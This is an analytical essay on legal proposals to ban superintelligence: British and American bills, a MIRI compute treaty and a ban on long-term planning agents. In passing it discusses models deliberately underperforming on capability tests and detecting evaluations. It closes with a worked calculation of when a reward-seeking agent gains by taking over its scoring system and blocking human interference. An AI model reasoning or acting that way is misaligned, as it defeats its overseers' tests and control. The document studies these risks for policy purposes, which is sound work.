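Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains the central definition. An AI system counts as a superintelligence if it could seriously harm British security through an ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

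This definition is based on outcomes and includes no benchmark, comparison with human intelligence or amount of computing power. A system that could shut down the army's communications and leave the country exposed would qualify even if it wrote badly, while one that surpassed every living mathematician would not if it could do nothing to threaten the state.

A perfectly obedient system would also qualify if it were powerful enough, because the clause does not distinguish between damage a system might do on its own initiative and on someone's orders. So the definition covers some systems that a ban on misalignment would miss, such as a hacking program that reliably follows a hostile government's instructions.

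The bill also gives developers very little credit for making a powerful system safe. Clause 8 requires a court deciding whether a developer was reckless to consider any extra precautions the developer took, but not those meant to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. A company therefore could not rely on years of alignment work.

Banning systems by capability makes sense because nobody can yet verify that alignment training has worked, and a model's good behaviour may not last. A thief who copied a well-behaved model could train it to behave badly, and it would keep most of its abilities. But the bill contains no procedure for permitting a superintelligence, so the ban would still apply even if researchers found a way to confirm that one was safe.

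### Precursors and offences

The bill would restrict "precursors", or things that lead towards superintelligence, so its limits would apply long before anyone could show that a company had built such a system. It names one resource, four skills and one "accelerant", and the government could add others by regulation.

| Precursor | What the British bill covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Computing power for AI | Suppliers chosen by the government must record and report who uses it |
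| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills, and may not set out to improve them |
| Accelerant | AI systems that do AI research with "material autonomy" | Nobody may pursue this intentionally |

Each skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". The bill defines that word by how little people contribute to the work, not by whether the system has goals of its own. If someone tells an agent to empty a bank account and then leaves it to work alone, the agent acts independently even though the theft was the person's idea, because the person has no meaningful control over the steps.

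The bill restricts "material" improvements in these skills, but having one is not an offence. Clause 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it a meaningful increase, based on the evidence reasonably available. The government may specify tests and thresholds, but their results would not be conclusive.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than judging how close it is to overpowering a state, but the comparison may still be inconclusive. Suppose a new model completes 33 of 50 hacking exercises and the old one completed 30. The success rate has risen from 60% to 66%, but the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the rise could easily be luck. With 5,000 exercises per model, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and the same rise would clearly be real. The experts would still have to decide whether six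 points was "meaningful", which more testing cannot determine.

Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. A security company that trained a model to break into networks could therefore commit the offence even if its only customers were hospitals testing their own security. Clause 7 expressly rules out the defence that the work was meant to do good. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, permits toxic chemicals for medicine and industry.

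A company that only wanted a better programming assistant would be in a less certain position. Programming and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge, so the assistant might also become materially better at hacking. If it did, clause 8 would presume that the company's work had carried a substantial risk. The prosecution would still have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have stopped.

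The government would also have to prescribe precautions, including filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the four skills. These rules must cover general abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill, which could include much of what makes current models useful. Clause 13 limits the rules by requiring that the burden on each developer be proportionate to the risk. It also requires the government to review, at least every six months, its published reasons for thinking that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary.

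The rule on AI research is more precise. A system acts with material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. An inspector could look for signed approvals, but a manager could satisfy the wording by approving 200 plans a day without reading them.

Individuals who develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or who intentionally pursue automated AI research, could face life imprisonment. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fine would be £1 billion, and a court could add up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the model and related material destroyed, unless investigators needed to keep them.

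### Two American definitions

The American bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first definition covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

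By September 23 the first definition had become narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and ABC News also reports that the system must exceed human ability. Dropping "match" makes a large difference because companies may build a system that equals people across many fields, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), well before they build one that surpasses people in most fields. The change from "a broad range" to "most" narrows the definition further, since a model that beats people in 30 of 100 fields could meet only the earlier wording.

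Neither version of this definition quite matches the danger that the sponsors describe. In an interview quoted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can no longer control it or turn it off. A system could outperform people at most mental work and still stop whenever its operator cut the power, while another could be mediocre at most things but very good at copying itself to other computers. The second definition is closer to Casar's concern, but it too describes what a system could do, so it would cover one that never resisted anyone.

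Besides the permanent ban, the bill would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

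People who violated the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution.

### The capacity to deceive

The American bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts differ on what happens when a system has one of them. Roll Call reports that Casar described a ban on such systems, but Stan reports that the section-by-section summary treats the ability to self-modify as a warning sign to watch for.

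The sponsors' earlier statements do not resolve this. Their September 3 summary separates the new agency's task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, from its task of supervising the destruction of superintelligence. That suggests a system with a dangerous capability would not have to be destroyed if its developer removed the capability. But the press release from the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes systems able to subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban.

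Monitoring is the more plausible reading, because a ban on every system with the capacity to deceive would forbid almost every chatbot. A model can deceive if it can write a convincing false statement, and small models far below the 10^25 threshold can do that. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on nearly all of them.

On either reading, the clause does not cover a model's disposition. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to convince volunteers that a false story is true, and it succeeds with 90 out of 100. This shows that the model has the capacity to deceive, but not how often it would lie without being told to, which might be never. Another model might lie constantly but so clumsily that it convinces nobody. A test of capacity would flag the first model, even though the second has the worse disposition.

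Removing the capacity to deceive would also remove some useful abilities. To mislead people, a model needs some idea of what they believe and what would change their minds. A tutor needs the same understanding to correct a student's mistake, and a fraud investigator needs it to recognise a scam. A developer can train a model to be less inclined to lie without removing that understanding, but the model would still be capable of deception.

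A system's capacity for self-modification depends on what it has access to. A model can change how it works when it runs as an agent that can edit the files containing its own instructions, but not when it runs in an ordinary chat window. A regulator would have to decide whether this capacity belonged to the model or to a particular customer's setup.

### Can a ban name the outcome?

A year before these bills, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, criticised outcome-based bans in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*. She argued that a ban on any AI that might lead to human extinction could not apply until the damage was done, when nobody would be left to enforce it. A workable ban, she wrote, would have to name the capabilities that make catastrophe possible and set exact thresholds for them.

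Hernandez also wanted strict liability, under which a company that crosses the line breaks the law, even if it was careful and didn't intend to. She points out that other laws already work similarly. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security before any breach occurs, and exporting restricted software without a licence can break American law whatever the exporter's intentions.

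Taken literally, her main argument does not defeat either bill, because both cover systems that could cause a disaster, and a system has that capacity before it uses it. A building inspector can likewise close an unsafe bridge before it collapses, but the inspector can calculate how much weight the bridge will bear. Nobody can calculate whether a model could overpower a government, and the only conclusive test would be to let it try. Her objection is therefore strong if revised to say that a system may have the capacity to cause a disaster before anyone can prove it, which could leave the law unable to act in time.

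Hernandez's preferred model is nuclear arms control, and she cites figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and delivery systems that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are clear, but they are not quite the bans her argument needs. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities to decide how much missing material would matter, and countries may lawfully hold far more under inspection. The missile figure comes from an arrangement that restricts exports. The thresholds also rest on physics, since a bomb needs a certain amount of material. Nobody knows of a comparable level of hacking skill at which a model becomes able to defeat a state.

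The British bill meets several of her demands anyway. It restricts development as well as sale, provides for prison as well as fines, and names skills close to her examples, which include acquiring resources on a large scale and systematic deception. However, it sets no numerical thresholds, and its most serious offences require intention or recklessness. The offence closest to strict liability is a separate one, which a company commits if it fails, without a reasonable excuse, to take the prescribed precautions.

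Full strict liability would be hard to combine with life sentences. Developers cannot always predict what a model will learn, so a researcher could take every recommended precaution and still produce a model that was good at hacking. Strict liability would also give companies a reason not to test for dangerous skills, because a positive result would be evidence against them. The British bill tries to avoid this problem by requiring the government to create a self-reporting scheme, so that people who took the prescribed measures are not afraid to disclose accidents.

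Another LessWrong writer, TsviBT, asked Hernandez whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is a problem, given that the law uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Courts decide what counts as reasonable care or dangerous driving without a numerical threshold. Hernandez replies that society can absorb a mistaken verdict in a murder trial but not a mistake about AGI. She adds that companies facing only fines would go right up to the limit of what the rule allows, as multinationals do with tax law.

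Her tax example partly supports the other side. Companies can plan around tax rules because the rules are detailed enough to show where the boundary is. A company might stay well away from the boundary if it was unsure where it was and its directors could go to prison for crossing it. But criminal law must also give people fair warning. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, and "exceeds human ability in most domains" would be an obvious target for such a challenge.

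Naming specific features would give fair warning, but a list can miss what matters. From 1994 to 2004, the US federal assault weapons ban covered certain guns by name. It also covered semi-automatic rifles that took detachable magazines and had at least two listed features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. The list was clear, but it included bayonet mounts, which few people had been worried about. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold rifles that fired the same bullets at the same rate.

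The same law restricted new magazines holding more than ten rounds, and magazine size more directly affects how many people a gunman can shoot before reloading. So a list can work, but only if its items contribute to the harm. Three of the four British precursor skills pass that test fairly well, since a system that cannot break into computers, manipulate people or obtain money would struggle to overpower a government. The fourth, developing dangerous technology, also gives a system direct means of harm. The American list is more mixed. It includes the ability to help design a biological weapon, which matters a great deal, and the ability to say something false, from which a regulator can learn very little.

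### One model under both bills

OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the model that did so well in AISI's cyber range and cheated so rarely on Gray Swan's tracker. Would either bill ban GPT-6.2 Astra if further testing found no sign that it pursued goals of its own?

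The September 3 wording of the American bill might well have covered a model that qualifies as AGI, because such a model matches people across a broad range of tasks, which would have been enough. Under the September 23 wording, the government would have to show that the model beats people in most domains, and whether it does depends on choices that the published definitions leave open.

A regulator has to choose which people to compare a model with. For example, a model tested in ten fields might beat the average adult in nine, the typical professional in six, and the best specialist in two. It would be a superintelligence by either of the first two standards, but not by the third. The regulator also has to choose how to count the fields. Listing bookkeeping, tax and auditing separately would give a good accounting model three wins, while listing only accounting would give it one.

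The amount of effort matters too. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will solve such a problem at least once in 100 attempts with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

A human expert might solve a given problem 60% of the time. Whether a model exceeds the expert depends on how many attempts it gets, what they cost, and whether anyone can recognise the correct answer among the failures. Tools and teams of agents also affect the comparison, because they can make a system much more capable without changing the underlying model.

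A capability test also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. A misaligned model facing a capability ban would have a reason to do badly on purpose, which would lead evaluators to underestimate it. A hidden disposition can therefore distort the capability tests that legislators chose in order to avoid judging dispositions. This problem is probably less serious than the difficulty of testing for disposition directly, because evaluators can train the model further on a task to bring out hidden skill, and a commercial model has to show its abilities to customers. But a good score is still stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a poor score is that it lacks one.

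The second American definition leaves a different gap. The model can break into a simulated corporate network, but disempowering humanity would require far more, and the September 3 summary does not specify how many copies of the model, how much money, or what access to assume. METR concluded that the models it reviewed were probably safe because of their limited capabilities, which suggests that a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a model of roughly similar power meets the definition.

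The British definition is easier to meet, because serious damage to one country's security is much less severe than the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that a model able to get through a well-defended corporate network could also get into a government one and "circumvent" the intelligence services. OpenAI could reply that the exercise was a simulation and that real security staff would notice and respond. Both arguments are reasonable, so OpenAI would probably win, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

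If the court did not find GPT-6.2 Astra to be a superintelligence, the British bill would let OpenAI keep operating it. But any material improvement in a successor's hacking ability would trigger the presumption of substantial risk, and deliberately training for that improvement would be an offence. The bill's most immediate effect on a company like OpenAI might therefore be to keep certain skills of its models near their current level, regardless of how the models behave.

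Clause 38 would limit that effect to activities for which a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. A laboratory in London that trained its models on foreign servers might fall under the bill because of its organisational work. A company that did everything in California would not commit the development offence.

Britain's Home Secretary, however, could issue an emergency direction without waiting for a court, even if the company had broken no rule. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that a precursor skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary to limit that risk. The direction could restrict the model's use for up to six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it. This is the most realistic power for officials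 to use against an existing model, since it requires reasonable belief rather than proof.

The bill also provides a sensible way to gather those reasons. Inspectors could demand access to a model, test it without the company watching, and forbid the company from keeping details of the test. That would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass the same test, although a model might still detect that it was being tested, even if the test was new to it.

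In the United States, the new department would monitor advanced systems and enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts. A court would still have to decide whether a person had committed a crime, but the published definitions do not specify a test for it to use.

Neither the American summary nor the British text exempts models already on the market. The American ban covers deployment as well as development, so a company could not keep selling a model that met either definition. The British bill makes it a separate offence to operate a superintelligence, and each day of operation would be a further offence. If GPT-6.2 Astra fell within a definition, OpenAI would have to withdraw it, even though it had been legal to build. If it did not, its legal status in the United States would depend on the charter rules that the new department eventually wrote.

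The pause is much easier to apply. It would cover a successor trained with at least 10^25 operations, regardless of how well the model behaved or whether it outperformed humans at any task. A regulator would need the developer's training records but would not have to define human ability.

### The critics and the sponsors' answer

Some critics of the American bill share its sponsors' fears but doubt that its ban is the right response. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that getting this right required "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between the United States and China.

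President Trump objects to the aim itself. The week the sponsors introduced the bill, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead of China. On that view, a domestic ban would give up that lead. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Supporters of the bill answer that waiting is also dangerous. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Casar rejects relying on voluntary commitments because, he says, no other industry gets to set rules based on its own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who is quoted by ABC News as saying that superintelligence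 could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games."

These are good arguments for acting before the evidence is complete. They support the bill's definition less well, because someone could accept them all and still prefer to restrict what models can access or to require approval for each use. Steinhauser asks for a more measured approach, but a system able to disempower humanity might not leave time for a second attempt at regulation.

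The sponsors also say that useful AI would continue. Casar hopes for medical breakthroughs, and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti told California Insider that a law could restrict the precursors to superintelligence while leaving many "benign specialised" applications alone. This is convincing for a program that only reads X-rays, but less so for general models, whose medical, programming and hacking abilities may improve together. A hospital might want the same general reasoning that a regulator wanted to restrict.

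Both bills respond to the fear of foreign competition by requiring their governments to seek an international ban. Sobel argues that Britain should use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to advance talks on a ban. But rival governments would need to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. They are unlikely to let foreign inspectors determine whether their best model exceeds human ability. Counting the computers used to train it may be easier.

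## A draft treaty that limits computing power

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft treaty based on counting computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, and they call most of its numbers best guesses.

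Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, and the draft does not require it. If a developer breaks the numerical limits without authorisation, the coalition assumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, even if the developer argues that the model was harmless.

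### The limits on training

Developers usually train a model in two stages, and the draft treaty limits both. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large collection of data. In post-training, developers adjust it with reinforcement learning and other methods.

| Training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---:|---|
| Any run | Below 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| Any run | 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only |
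| Any run | Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exception |
| Later training, including any further training of existing models | Above 10^23 | Banned |

The main limit, 10^24 operations, is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year. Countries could keep running these models, partly because people have already downloaded many of them and no government could get the copies back. The 10^23 limit on later training would stop anyone from changing them much.

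For a training run in the middle band, the developer's government would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each country could block the other's training runs in this band.

The coalition's technical body could also pause a run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", though the draft does not define "worrisome". A model's disposition can therefore matter only as a reason to pause a run that inspectors are already watching.

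### Finding and watching the chips

These limits would have little effect if developers could train in secret, so much of the draft concerns AI chips. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

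The figure of 16 is based on an estimate that one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second under realistic but optimistic conditions. At that rate, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

Inspectors at a declared facility could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

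Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet at the speed given above, 1,000 hidden chips could reach the 10^24 limit in 12 days, and 100 could in about four months.

A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection. If the coalition's Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, the draft relies on spying and on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

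### Counting before a model exists

The strongest argument for the draft is that an inspector can count operations before there is a model to judge. The number is roughly

chips × operations per second × seconds.

A company that plans to run 10,000 H100s for ten days would use about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, more than eight times the limit. The inspector can refuse permission without determining the future model's goals. The model has not been trained yet, so it also cannot recognise a test or hide what it can do, and evaluation awareness is not a problem.

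Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly. They limit computing power instead, which they call "an available proxy," because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. They compare their limits to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is a little generous, because kilotons measure the explosion itself, while operations measure only an input to making a model.

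The number of operations used to train a model also doesn't indicate its disposition. Suppose two laboratories each train a model of the same design with 9 × 10^23 operations. One rewards its model for passing software tests by any means, and the other penalises cheating. The two models could end up with very different dispositions, but the draft would treat them the same. AISI found that the details of training substantially affect cheating, which suggests the example is realistic.

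The draft is meant to limit H, the harm a misaligned system could do, and does not estimate p, the chance that a system is misaligned. It is also deliberately over-inclusive. Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 limit because they expect models at that level, built with current methods, not to be dangerous. If they are right, a model slightly above the limit is probably harmless too, but the draft bans it to leave a margin for error.

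### How efficiency weakens a limit

A fixed limit on operations restrains capability only if developers cannot get much more out of each operation. They do get more every year, by improving their algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They used the same S-shaped curve as the model of ability testing described earlier, with the difficulty of a benchmark in place of the difficulty of a task. Once each model has a capability score, researchers can compare how much computing power models from different years needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount falls about sixfold a year. A result that takes 10^25 operations now would therefore take

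10^25 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

in two years. That run is ten times over the draft's limit today, but in two years it would fall in the band where inspectors can approve it.

The same arithmetic applies to the lower limit. At a sixfold annual gain, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take 10^22 in about 2.6 years. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in a week, without anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold annual gain, which would extend the time to 4.2 years. Hardware is also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and concludes that inspectors will have to monitor a growing amount of computing power.

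These estimates may not hold for small training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If many real improvements are like that, unmonitored developers will catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests.

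Recent evidence from Anthropic is less reassuring. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes later training and calls it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most", and that the harm to such agreements depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require.

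Some agreements would fare worse than others. The MIRI limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26 operations, and a run of 10^26 would take 16 H100s about 200 years. But some of the Claude models used considerably less than 10^26, and if efficiency improves sixfold each year, even a hundredfold margin lasts only 2.6 years. At that rate, the limits could not hold for the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

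### The thresholds already in law

Kaplan's statement has more immediate consequences for California, whose AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Neither law bans a model for crossing its threshold.

Computing power used in later training counts toward the SB 53 threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold must publish information about the model when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It must not punish whistleblowers. If its annual revenue is over $500 million, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

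The European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the provider of a model below it.

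As models grow, more of them exceed any fixed computing threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028. Regulators could probably handle that many sets of safety documents. The American superintelligence bill would pause development at the same threshold, which would burden developers of harmless models far more than documentation does.

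The research group Epoch AI points out that regulators who use compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense if the purpose is to select the few largest models for closer inspection. A treaty meant to keep capability below a fixed level has to lower the threshold over time, because the same amount of computation yields more capability each year.

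Both problems now affect California's law, SB 53. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss some highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic described that threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. *Training Compute Thresholds* had similarly recommended that regulators update their thresholds and add other measures.

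### Later training and longer thinking

A threshold that counts only pre-training misses a growing part of what makes models capable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. The speedup roughly coincided with greater use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

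Some of Kaplan's figures, which the Japanese news site oaoage reproduced, show how much training after pre-training can improve a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, yet scored only 137. Later training therefore improved o1 more than better pre-training improved GPT-4.5.

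The MIRI draft counts later training, but its definitions do not specify how to count a series of runs on the same model. Suppose a developer trains an existing model 12 times, using 9 × 10^21 operations each time. No single run needs approval, but together they use 1.08 × 10^23 operations, more than the limit for one run of later training. Sixteen H100s could finish all 12 in about 80 days. The coalition could treat this as evasion if it found out.

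The computation used to run a model is harder to limit than the computation used to train it. A developer can run a finished model for longer on a problem, give it more attempts or run many copies together. None of this counts as training, however many operations it takes.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may come to depend less on large training runs, and they describe OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign of this. They also accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive monitoring. The coalition would therefore have to act before anyone trained such a model.

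The draft treaty reflects a judgement that the models existing at the time could not obviously speed up progress towards superintelligence very much. That judgement is already partly out of date, since McCandlish says AI is starting to do more of the research on algorithms. If countries signed the treaty in 2027, they could keep running any models they had already trained, including any that were misaligned.

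Another way to use computing power as a proxy is to limit how companies divide it among different kinds of work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose this division to an independent auditor and cap the share they use to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by about a year. A cap on the total would cover small experiments and repeated later training, which a limit on each training run can miss. But the auditor would have to decide which experiments were meant to make models more capable, and that may be unclear when a company is trying to make its models both safer and more useful.

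### Lower limits and forbidden research

One of the draft's two main ways to deal with rising efficiency is to lower the limits. The technical body would test models trained within the rules to find out how much capability a given number of operations now produced. Its director could change the training limits or the permitted size of a chip cluster immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

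Lowering the limits further would affect more harmless users. To offset a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, the coalition would have to reduce the 16-chip allowance to a single chip in about a year and a half, or in two and a half years if the gain were threefold. By then the rules would cover university departments and small companies that had no interest in building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

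The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This is meant to guard against sudden advances as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to an estimate the drafters cite. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power than any current method.

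A successful research ban would keep the training limits effective for much longer. If it slowed efficiency gains to a hypothetical 20% a year, a hundredfold improvement would take about 25 years instead of 2.6. Without the ban, the rest of the draft could become ineffective within a few years.

Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research that greatly improves the training of general-purpose models or sharply reduces the computing power they need. It would also cover research on better AI chips and on methods of training a model across scattered sites. A new research division would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and nobody could conduct, fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance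 general abilities.

To enforce this, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly track that many people, but Scher and colleagues admit that a small group pursuing an unusual idea on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Interviews would also become less useful if AI agents did more of the research, because a few people could then supervise work that once needed a large team.

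The treaty could restrict a considerable amount of harmless work. A student who found a way to train translation models with a tenth of the electricity might be breaking the law if the method also worked for general-purpose models. Engineers could not freely design more efficient AI chips, even for hospitals that wanted to run existing software more cheaply. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto them.

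The draft might also restrict some alignment research. A method that makes a model better at following its developer's intentions can also make it more capable, and the draft exists partly to give researchers time to find such methods. The research division would have to decide whether each project would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence. That requires predicting where an idea will lead, which is much harder than counting operations.

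The coalition would still have to judge dispositions eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Someone would then have to decide whether those methods produced systems with the right goals.

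## Proposals to ban agents by training method or autonomy

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, proposes a ban based on what developers train a model to do rather than how much computing power they use. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The paper argues that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", because safety tests are unlikely to reveal whether such an agent would try to escape human control.

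### From reward to takeover

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical score, called a reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high rewards. People control the scoring system and can withhold the reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent therefore has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if it gets the chance. It could then set its own reward to the maximum, and would gain by preventing anyone from interfering.

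An invented example shows why the time horizon matters. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point a day, and its operators give it 0.9 on average for good work. Over T days, obedience earns 0.9T. The agent could instead spend 30 days earning nothing while it tries to take over the scoring system. If it succeeds, it earns the full point every day afterwards, and if it fails, it earns nothing. With a 95% chance of success, trying pays when

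0.95(T − 30) > 0.9T,

which requires T to be more than 570 days. An agent that counts reward over the next 100 days does better by obeying, while one that counts reward over 1,000 days does better by trying. If the chance of success were 90% or lower, trying would never pay. The danger therefore requires both a long horizon and a lot of ability, and the proposed ban covers only agents that have both.

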